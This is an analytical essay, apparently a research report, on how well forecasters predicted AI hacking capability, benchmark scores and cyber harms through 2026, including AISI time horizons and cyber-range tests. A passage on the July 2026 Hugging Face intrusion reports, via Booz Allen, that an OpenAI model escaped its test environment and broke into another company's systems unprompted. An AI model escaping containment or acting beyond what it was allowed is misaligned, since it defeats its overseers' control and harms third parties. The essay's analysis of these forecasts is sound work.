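AISI measures the pace of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each point in time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, or grew almost threefold a year. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

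Part of the change between November and February may come from the period AISI chose. The February estimate starts with the first reasoning models, and progress before them was slower. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar pattern in a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten professional security experts. Lyptus found that capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024.

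The February figure doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving out one at a time moves it only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to an earlier estimate by an independent researcher. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, recalls finding a doubling time of about 5 months in June 2025, using five hacking benchmarks and one attempt per task.

| Estimate | When made | Doubling time | Success rate |
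|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, hacking | June 2025 | About 5 months | 50% |
| AISI, hacking | November 2025 | 8 months | 50% and 80% |
| AISI, hacking since late 2024 | February 2026 | 4.7 months | 80% |
| Lyptus, hacking since 2024 | 2026 | 5.7 months | 50% |
| AISI from METR's data, software since late 2024 | May 2026 | 4.2 months | 80% |

These studies agree more closely on how fast the horizon grows than on how long it is. Peters put the 50% horizon of the best models at 6 minutes in June 2025. Lyptus put it at about three hours for models released the following February, which is 30 times as long after eight months. At the growth rate either study measured, it should have roughly tripled. The difference must come mostly from the tasks, the number of attempts and the token budget, so a horizon from one study can't serve as a baseline for another. For the same reason, none of these figures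 can show whether Dean's 2025 forecast of a 50-minute hacking horizon was right, since he defined it by the time a top team of five would need for real tasks.

By May 2026 AISI's own tasks had become too easy. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth too once AISI lifted the token limit. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. The horizons it calculated with the limit understate what the models can do.

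AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, so a model above the curve doesn't strictly refute a forecast. But a plan based on the 8-month figure in November would have been badly out of date by spring.

### Whether the Mythos results were overstated

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and gave it to selected organizations so that they could fix their software first. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking tests and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence to settle the argument.

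Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5). On that trend, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have arrived around November 2026 instead of April. The index includes AISI's tests, so this result isn't fully independent of AISI's finding.

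The sceptics had reasons for their view. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about level with GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger one. Many of the tests, including Cybench, were also close to saturation, and when two models both score near the maximum, a test can't measure the gap between them. Newer, harder tests showed the gap.

Most of the index measures how well a model exploits a vulnerability that somebody has already described. Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering new vulnerabilities much less clear. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had also put up to $100 million of free model use into the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

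In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than older tools, but Mozilla rated it as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI thinks the jump in exploiting flaws was real, and that the main gains in finding them were probably fewer false alarms and better judgments about which flaws matter.

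Vulnerability counts are difficult to use for checking a forecast of capability because they depend on how much effort people put into looking for vulnerabilities, and that effort suddenly increased a lot in spring 2026.

### The expert panel and the general time horizon

While AISI was revising its hacking trend, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) was forecasting METR's time horizon for software tasks in general. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of LEAP's survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon on record was 1.5 hours. Participants forecast what the record would be at the end of the year and when a model would reach eight hours.

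| | Median for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Mythos with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for December and 18 minutes below the experts'. The question is still open, but it is about the longest horizon by year-end, so later models can only raise the answer. A 13% improvement on the May result would make all three median forecasts too low.

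The experts had expected the horizon to slightly more than double in eight months, which means doubling about every seven months. Since late 2024, it had been doubling closer to every four months, and extending that trend would have given a more accurate forecast. The experts also had a clue, since Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview since April 7, though METR hadn't yet published its measurement. The participants in the biology survey were in much the same position in early 2025, when OpenAI had released o1 but its virology score was still unpublished.

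METR's reading comes from a single model, which AISI's evidence suggests was unusually far ahead. If that model was a one-off, the year-end record might still be close to the forecasts, and the panel would look well calibrated through luck. The eight-hour forecasts are a harder test, because eight hours is less than one and a half doublings above the May reading and the median expert did not expect it until 2030.

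### Simulated networks

Short tasks don't show whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack, so AISI tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. In results AISI published in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Both models can therefore complete the range, but the results are only weak evidence about which is better, because with so few attempts, equally good models would show a gap this large more than a third of the time.

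Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before, including the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested earlier in the spring. Forecasters usually assume that progress comes when a company releases a new model, but this improvement came from a later version of the same model.

Both networks were small and had no defenders, and the attacker already had a way in. The models could also use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit on the short tasks. In its April evaluation of Mythos Preview, AISI said it would next build test networks with hardened systems, monitoring and real-time response.

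The hardest of the new ranges so far is Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps. Unlike the older ranges, it contained no deliberate route to the goal. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

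Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs of the runs, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of successes.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

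OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September, so AISI's forecast was already wrong by then, although nobody could know it until the institute ran the test. The forecast has no Brier score because AISI didn't publish a probability with it. The forecasters had designed the test and had early access to the leading models, but they were still too cautious by at least several months.

An error in AISI's setup of the network may have helped the models. It let them reach internal systems that they should have had to work their way towards, though they still had no passwords. The prediction was about the range as AISI meant to build it, but the models solved an easier version. Whether they could have solved the intended one is unknown, and AISI plans to test both starting points in future.

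However, the error can't easily explain the gap between models. It was a fault in the range itself, so GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular with OpenAI, also reports a large gap, with GPT-6 Astra solving 86 of 226 challenges on real systems and GPT-5.6 Sol solving 34.

In December, AISI said that hacking capabilities had grown faster in 2026 than it had forecast, even though it had kept raising its forecasts during the year, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy"*. A forecaster who keeps having to revise in the same direction is probably revising by too little each time. If the forecasts had used all the available evidence, progress would have been about as likely to fall short of them as to exceed them. AISI now sees no evidence that the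 acceleration will slow down, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Zero Energy was still very different from a real company. It had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. There were no cloud services and no real users. Not all of these omissions make the test easier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organizations on security, says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

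### What the NCSC expected of attackers

In May 2025, the NCSC published its own forecast about real attacks in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It judged that the "development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027" and that skilled attackers would still have to take part. The NCSC ties words such as "unlikely" to ranges of probability, so the forecast is more precise than most official warnings. Its end date is less precise, because "to 2027" could mean the start or end of that year.

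Six months later, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. The background note to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) gives Anthropic's estimate that AI carried out about 80% to 90% of the campaign autonomously. If it is right, people still did some of the work. The NCSC had also expected skilled attackers to work alongside AI in this way.

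The campaign fits poorly with the rest of the NCSC's description, though. The NCSC expected skilled attackers to experiment with automating parts of an attack. Less than a year into the roughly two-year period the assessment covers, an AI did at least four fifths of the work in this campaign, which goes well beyond that.

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which nobody had told OpenAI's agents to carry out, is much harder to reconcile with the NCSC's forecast. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that discovered unknown vulnerabilities, escaped from its test environment and broke into another company's working systems. Booz Allen is a consultancy with a commercial interest in the threat, which gives it a reason to say that the AI completed every stage of an attack by itself. But by that account, the intrusion was fully automated, end-to-end and advanced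 in any ordinary sense of the word.

As a forecast of what AI would be able to do, the NCSC's judgement failed months before the forecast period ended. It may still hold if it covered only threats from people who mean harm, which is a fair reading of a document about "threat actors". Nobody developed this intrusion as a weapon, and criminals and foreign governments didn't have the model. But Booz Allen also says that suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August. If investigators confirm this and find that people played no essential part, the judgement will have failed on the narrower reading too.

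One such event doesn't make "unlikely" an unreasonable forecast. For an event that happened, the Brier score would be 0.49 if "unlikely" meant 30%, and 0.81 if it meant 10%. The assessment's statement that "technical surprise is likely" has held up well. So has its view that the most important development would be AI that helps to find and exploit vulnerabilities, the skills at issue with Mythos Preview. Many of its other judgements were almost certain to prove right, such as that AI would make some elements of hacking more efficient.

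In December 2026 Haigh told organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according to Help Net Security, which taken literally includes the NCSC's own analyses. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks by themselves, but he didn't think the Zero Energy result proved that AI could reliably break into a well-protected organization or get past a capable security team.

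Haigh's post also expects open-weight models, which anyone can download, to reach hacking ability comparable to the Astra models during 2027. He bases this on AISI's finding that open models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. In July 2026 AISI had put the delay at four to seven months, and at six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Even a ten-month delay after GPT-6 Astra's release would end in July 2027, so the forecast could still prove correct if the gap widened again.

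### A question about attacks on infrastructure

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a program that collected forecasts from analysts, subject experts and members of the public, asked whether an AI-enabled cyberattack by a state would cause significant disruption to critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 1, 2026. The question opened on December 19, 2025, and 67 people forecast it. The crowd's final forecast was 4%, and the question resolved "no".

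That gives a Brier score of 0.0016, which overstates the crowd's skill because the forecast was made on the last day, when almost no time remained for an attack. The program's archive also has a question about Russian cyberattacks with physical effects on energy or transport, with or without AI. The final forecast on that question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 18 months, will a Russian government cyber attack occur*, was also 4%.

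The earlier forecasts are more informative. One forecaster's page in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows the crowd's forecast at 15% about a month after January 12, down from 20%. If an attack was equally likely on every day, the shorter time remaining would alone have lowered the forecast from 20% to about 17%, so people hadn't changed their minds much. The January forecast scores 0.04, which is still good, though one "no" outcome isn't enough to tell whether 20% was too high.

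The outcome depended a good deal on the rules. A two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million was enough disruption, and reports that called an attack "AI-powered" would satisfy the AI condition. However, a government or an established security company also had to link the attack to a state, and pure espionage didn't count. The campaign that Anthropic disclosed was pure espionage, so it would not have counted even if it had happened later. The Hugging Face intrusion came after the deadline, had no state behind it and didn't hit critical infrastructure.

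Attacks in the autumn came closer to meeting RAND's criteria. The Jakarta Post reports separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Engadget says an AI-powered hack took down some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days. RAND's list included UK government services, and days of disruption far exceed the two-hour threshold. Had the question's deadline been the end of 2026, the answer would have depended on whether a credible source attributed the attack to a state.

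An older question set a much higher bar. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether people would widely blame such a disaster on an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. RAND's question also got a low forecast, and that event didn't happen either. Both results are consistent with serious attacks lagging far behind test scores, but also with forecasters giving low probabilities to anything dramatic.

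In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurs, would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives a roughly 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The causes mentioned most often included cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

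Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, a Romanian account of a Financial Times article, reports a far more alarming forecast from Dario Amodei, who warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Press accounts of his 2023 testimony dropped an important condition, so it would be unwise to score him on this third-hand version. In the same article, Robert Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, says things are less bad than people like to imagine but worse than most realize. He and many other specialists in the article think that talk of catastrophe distracts from the AI-assisted crime already under way.

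### Losses from cybercrime

LEAP's forecasts of financial losses use the FBI's annual total for cyber-enabled crime, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Participants forecast the total under two scenarios, slow and rapid AI progress through 2030. The first two rows of the table give the median expert's forecasts, in billions of dollars. The last row assumes that losses keep growing at the 2022 to 2025 rate, about 27% a year.

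| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 25 | 35 | 46 |
| Rapid AI progress | 31 | 50 | 70 |
| Growth of 2022–2025 continued | 27 | 43 | 87 |

All these forecasts are unresolved. For 2026 and 2028, the simple trend lies between the forecasts for the two scenarios. By 2031 it is above both, so the median expert expects growth in losses to slow even if AI comes to match the best human workers. In the rapid scenario, the experts gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more, so they considered the trend possible but high.

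They may be right, since the trend rests on only two years of totals and few things grow by 27% a year for long. But human forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat two crude rules, one of which was to extend the current trend, and the LEAP panel's horizon forecast also fell below the trend.

These forecasts are conditional on AI progress through 2030, so the FBI's figure for 2026 won't show which was better. The $6 billion gap between the two forecasts for 2026 is odd, because when the survey closed in June, more than five months of the year had already passed under the same conditions. The experts may have reasoned that high losses in 2026 would be an early sign of rapid AI progress.

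These losses are only loosely related to results on hacking tests. Many participants expected AI to raise losses mainly through deception, such as deepfakes and personalized messages that persuade people to send money, which requires none of the skills tested in AISI's ranges. Fraud could therefore push losses to $50 billion even if models got no better at hacking, and hacking scores could keep rising without much effect on the total.

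A single large theft can also change the total more than any trend. Antena 3 reports that hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2026, the largest heist in history. It doesn't say what part AI played, and the FBI's figures may not include the full loss. If they do, that theft alone will exceed the difference between the slow and rapid forecasts for the year.

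## Why the forecasts missed

Forecasters underestimated AI test scores but overestimated what novices with LLMs would achieve in a laboratory. The median forecaster expected about five times as many of these novices to complete the core laboratory tasks as actually did. A general tendency to underestimate AI can't explain both errors. Most forecasts of attacks and losses haven't resolved yet.

### Not knowing what AI could already do

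Out-of-date information is the best explanation for the missed virology forecast. Participants predicted that the milestone would come after 2030, not knowing that models already outscored most individual virologists.

AI researchers have made the same mistake about their own field. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, surveyed leading researchers in 2016 and asked a mostly new group the same questions in 2022. Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly* compares both sets of answers with what happened. The 2022 group's median date for an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027, although an AI had beaten a former champion in 2019. Their median date for AI that could write simple sorting programs was 2025, but AI had done that in 2021.

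But these researchers also forecast badly when their information was current. ChatGPT came out three months after the 2022 survey ended, and the judges Alexander relied on ruled that it reached five more of the milestones. The median forecasts for those milestones were four to ten years, about the same as for problems that really were hard.

Alexander suspects that many people have no worked-out view and name a number of years that sounds reasonable. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the typical forecast date moved three years later, half as far as it would have if researchers had always named the same number of years. (Only 45 of the 740 people in the second survey had also answered the first, so few of them were postponing their own forecasts.) The biologists who expected most of the very different capabilities in their survey between 2030 and 2040 may also have been choosing dates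 that sounded reasonable.

We can test this explanation on the AI Digest survey, because we know which starting figures its participants saw. Epoch AI found that some participants reasoned from an old score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified, the software test, probably because the organizers added o3's 71.7% several weeks after the survey opened. Starting from the old score should have made the forecasts too low, but the median forecast was 7 points too high.

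On FrontierMath, the mathematics test, the starting figure was too high rather than out of date. OpenAI had measured o3 at about 24%, but Epoch AI, whose own tests determined the outcome of the forecasting question, got about 18.7%. People who answered after o3's announcement forecast a score about 10 points too high.

Survey participants underestimated AI companies' revenue partly because they were shown an old figure. They saw a combined annual total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Their median forecast was $16 billion, 3.4 times the figure they saw. The same growth from the true total would have given about $22 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The old figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the miss, and the rest came from faster growth than participants expected.

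### The Cybench miss in log-odds

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing progress on tests. Going from 90% to 95% halves a model's remaining errors, while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. The log-odds scale, ln(p/(1−p)), accounts for this by spreading out scores near 0% and 100%.

Participants saw a Cybench score of 35% and forecast 62%, and the outcome was 82%. The actual gain was 47 percentage points, about 1.7 times the 27 points they forecast. In log-odds, the starting score is ln(0.35/0.65), or −0.62, the forecast is 0.49, and the outcome is 1.52. On that scale, the actual gain of about 2.14 was about 1.9 times the forecast gain of about 1.11.

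The table repeats the calculation for the survey's other tests, starting from the best scores before o3. It leaves out RE-Bench, where scores can exceed 1.

| Test | Forecast gain in log-odds | Actual gain | Actual divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 1.11 | 2.14 | 1.9 |
| OSWorld | 1.53 | 2.10 | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 3.49 | 3.52 | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.79 | 1.24 | 0.7 |

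In this unit, the SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high and the OSWorld forecast too low by about the same factor, although the SWE-bench Verified forecast missed by far fewer points.

Log-odds is a better measure of the Cybench miss than percentage points, but thinking in percentage points didn't cause the miss. If participants had started from o1's score of 45%, adding their forecast gain would have given 72% in percentage points and 71% in log-odds, because the choice of unit barely matters in the middle of the range. Pimpale and colleagues used an S-shaped curve, which works in log-odds, and still forecast only 66%. The out-of-date starting score doesn't explain the whole miss either. Even measured from 45%, progress was about 1.5 times what the panel forecast.

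The unit used to measure progress matters much more when scores are near zero. On FrontierMath, where the best score was 2%, people who answered before o3 had a median forecast of about 11%, and the outcome was 40.7%. Progress was more than four times what they expected when measured in percentage points, but about twice when measured in log-odds, which is almost the same as on Cybench. A forecaster who sees a model go from 2% to 4% and expects it to keep gaining two points at a time will be badly wrong a year later.

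### The older trend and the newer one

Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, admits he made that mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) gives another reason his early forecasts were too low. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last or progress would fall back to the older trend. Many of his forecasts were about halfway between the two trends, but the faster one continued.

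Lyptus estimates that the horizon for hacking has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. A forecast halfway between these two growth rates will be too low if the faster trend holds, and the error grows with time. Over one year, the slower trend multiplies the horizon by 2.3 and the faster one by 4.3. The halfway forecast multiplies it by 3.2, which is about a quarter too low. Over two years, the faster trend multiplies the horizon by 18.5 and the halfway forecast by 10, which is almost half too low.

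That forecast was sensible for someone who didn't know which trend would hold, and it would have been too high if progress had slowed. It is harder to defend in 2026, when LEAP's experts still expected METR's time horizon to double about every seven months, although the recent trend was closer to every four months.

This explanation also fits the work of Pimpale and colleagues, since nearly all their data predated reasoning models. It doesn't fit SWE-bench Verified, where the forecasts were too high. It also can't explain the low forecasts in the 2022 tournament, because the faster trend hadn't begun.

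Todd also ranks groups of forecasters by their accuracy over the 18 months to October 2026. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it by less. He says leaders of AI companies were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic, and only a little. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted for six months' time took six to 18 months. "A little" understates the error at the upper end of that range, where progress took three times as long as they predicted.

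He compares forecasts, many of them from LEAP, with the latest figures. In August 2025 he forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected, but they had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

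Todd's review is informal. He chose the questions himself, and some of them don't close until the end of 2026. He also grades his own forecasts, though he is frank about them. Three of his five formal forecasts are within the ranges he gave, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. One forecast that is still open, that the leading companies will reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, may prove too high. The ranking is probably right about which groups expected more from AI in this period, but it doesn't measure their skill.

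Company leaders look worse on a list that counts only whether a prediction came true on time. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers eleven predictions, five of which had outcomes by September. The only one that came true was that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. The site seeks out the most prominent predictions, so its list probably contains more bold ones than a fair sample would. It also counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, but under Todd's rule that prediction would be nearly right.

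### What companies would publish

AI Digest participants who worried that companies would keep high hacking scores quiet could forecast a low score without doubting what AI could do.

The worry that high scores would go unpublished would have to be strong to explain the whole miss. For example, a participant might privately expect the best model to reach 82% on Cybench and see only a 10% chance that it will stay below 62%. Her median forecast of the known score would fall to 62% only if she also saw about a 44% chance that nobody would publish a score above 62% (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.10 is about 0.50). Some participants may have been that worried, but only a few dozen of the 345 explained their forecasts in writing.

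Epoch AI thinks the same worry played a small part in the panel's low forecast for OpenAI's rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It can't have been the main reason, because it applied equally to hacking and autonomy, where the panel thought higher ratings were more likely than not. In their written explanations, people doubted that models could give non-experts much help with biology.

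Outside organizations ran the virology and METR time horizon tests, so low forecasts for those can't be explained by saying that forecasters expected AI companies to hide their own results.

### Whether the wrong people answered

Virologists had the highest and least accurate median forecasts for the laboratory trial. Ordinary comparisons between the groups were inconclusive, but a ranking by Parry and colleagues of the panel's accuracy on 12 questions about the trial is more suggestive. The top 15 people included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If all three groups had been equally accurate, there would have been about a 1.5% chance that none of the 17 virologists made the top 15.

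That makes it fairly likely that the virologists really were worse at forecasting this trial. The evidence is weaker than 1.5% suggests, because we noticed the pattern only after seeing the result, and Parry and colleagues say their choice of the top fifth was arbitrary. All 12 questions were also about the same 153 novices, so a virologist who assumed that novices would learn quickly would have been wrong on several questions at once.

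The virologists greatly overestimated what even beginners with only the internet could do. Experts on viruses don't necessarily know what beginners are capable of, and people who have used a technique for years may forget how hard it was to learn. A panel of people who teach first-year laboratory courses might have made better forecasts, but nobody seems to have asked one.

Superforecasters were less accurate than domain experts at forecasting AI test scores in the 2022 tournament, and Todd's review suggests the same. The two groups differ less in LEAP's surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the groups gave similar forecasts on most questions in late 2025, and that experts tended to predict more progress where the two groups disagreed.

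By spring 2026, superforecasters had come to give earlier dates than experts on some AI questions. LEAP's superforecasters expected an eight-hour time horizon in 2028, while its experts expected it in 2030. Superforecasters also gave the earlier date in Halstead and Righetti's small survey on computer worms. Relying on either group alone would not have made the virology forecasts accurate, because both put the milestone years too late.

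### Reasons to doubt that forecasters are too slow

A sceptic could accept these misses but doubt that they form a pattern, because some of the tests are very small. In LEAP's late 2025 survey, for example, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, so AI appeared to make five years of forecast progress within weeks.

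But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would get five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the best of several such models would score that high more often. Todd gives a figure of 53% for the end of 2025, which luck can't plausibly explain, so the forecast was too low, but five solved problems were too few to show that it was off by five years.

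The misses are also related, so a dozen low forecasts from the same few years are much weaker evidence than a dozen independent ones would be. Epoch AI notes that models which do well on one of the AI Digest tests tend to do well on the others, perhaps because all five partly measure the same general ability. If every pair of n forecasting errors has a correlation of r, the errors give about as much information about the average error as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones would. With a correlation of 0.5, twelve misses give less information than two independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but it can't be close to 1, since the same panel's forecasts were too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified.

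Forecasts of arrival dates create another bias. If someone predicts that a capability will arrive in 2035, we may learn next month that her date was too late, but we can't learn that it was too early until 2035 has passed. An early count of misses will therefore contain too many dates that were too late, even if the forecasters are well calibrated.

The biology survey asked about thirteen scenarios. Suppose participants had given each capability a 3% chance of arriving by the end of April 2025, and the arrivals were independent of one another. Even if those probabilities were exactly right, there was a 33% chance that at least one capability would arrive by then and a 6% chance that at least two would. The Forecasting Research Institute has confirmed one early arrival and calls a second likely. Taken alone, one early arrival is weak evidence that the forecasts were poor. Cybench is better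 evidence because its question had a fixed date, and the score on that date could have been above or below the forecast.

Publicity makes all this worse, because the press reports a survey showing that experts were wrong by five years but not an almost exact forecast on RE-Bench.

Another objection is that the milestones are easier than their names suggest. "Matching a top team of virologists" meant answering written questions as well as the team did. Epoch AI notes that even tests designed to capture practical laboratory skills leave out much of the complexity of real work. The evaluations also arguably don't measure the physical obstacles that make some people sceptical about AI-assisted bioweapons.

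The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar case about AI in general. Testers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they tend to choose tidy ones. Naam interprets data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI as showing that the tasks it can handle there are much shorter than METR's tests suggest. He also finds that the length of the real tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict.

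Naam's evidence covers only a few months at OpenAI, but both it and the laboratory trial support a distinction between test scores and real work. Forecasters who extrapolate from test scores can expect progress in real work to be much faster than it is, even when they underestimate how quickly the scores themselves will rise. His objection doesn't excuse the low forecasts for Cybench or METR's time horizon, because those questions named the test and participants could have allowed for its being easy. People also sometimes underestimate AI's practical value. The AI Digest panel underestimated revenue, which depends on what customers will pay for, by almost half.

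### Forecasts that were right or too fast

Many forecasts of AI progress were right or predicted faster progress than occurred, so people don't always underestimate AI. Alexander counts six milestones that came earlier than the 2016 researchers expected and six that came later or were overdue, and only one outcome fell outside their 90% ranges. His grading involves some judgement, but the researchers forecast AI progress well.

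The AI Digest survey is the best check on selective reporting because the organizers chose its five tests in advance and published every result. Two forecasts were clearly too low, two were almost exact and one was too high. Participants also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

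Even professionals who followed the tests closely sometimes predicted faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI's analyst wrote in May 2025 that he expected the FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and he thought even 75% wasn't unreasonable. The score reached 40.7%. He thinks he gave too much weight to o3's sudden jump from 2% to around 25%, a mistake many survey participants also made. Telling forecasters to pay more attention to the latest model is therefore not enough, because it would have improved the virology forecasts but made the FrontierMath forecasts worse.

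Forecasts of broad economic effects have held up better than forecasts of scores. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and Todd says there hasn't been one.

The four famous misses from the 2022 tournament should also count for somewhat less, because they were its biggest surprises on AI. Even so, forecasts of test scores have been too low more often than too high, across several panels and years. Forecasts about novices in a laboratory were too high, but that finding comes from one trial with mid-2025 models. Forecasts of attacks have been tested little beyond a few questions where the crowd gave low odds and nothing happened, and LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime losses can't be checked yet.

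## How to project offensive capability from here

A company or government preparing for AI-enabled attacks has to plan before every open forecast resolves. It can move experts' dates earlier, extend a measured trend, or model the steps between a test score and real damage. It can also start work when AI models reach a set score on a test, instead of planning around dates.

### Moving expert dates earlier

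Forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low, but correcting a new forecast by the size of an old error can make it less accurate. On the hacking test Cybench, the actual gain in log-odds was 1.9 times what the AI Digest panel had forecast. Multiplying the log-odds gain the same panel forecast for SWE-bench Verified by 1.9 raises its forecast from 88% to 97%. The actual score was 80.9%, so the correction increases the error from 7 points to 16.

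The correction does even worse on the laboratory trial. Forecasters expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with LLMs as well. Stretching that expected benefit by a factor of 1.9 raises the second figure to 48%, but only 5.2% completed them. A factor fitted to the laboratory result would lower the Cybench forecast, which was already too low.

Correcting forecast dates is no easier. If a panel expects a milestone in six years and it arrives in under four months, as roughly happened with the virology test, the implied correction is to divide forecast times by about 20, which would turn every ten-year forecast into a six-month one.

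It is probably better to give experts more current information before they forecast than to adjust their forecasts afterward. Organizers can show them the latest test scores, including unpublished ones if developers will share them, and ask separate questions about test scores, what people can do with AI, and harm. This would have helped with the virology forecast, but not with the FrontierMath one.

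### Extending a measured trend

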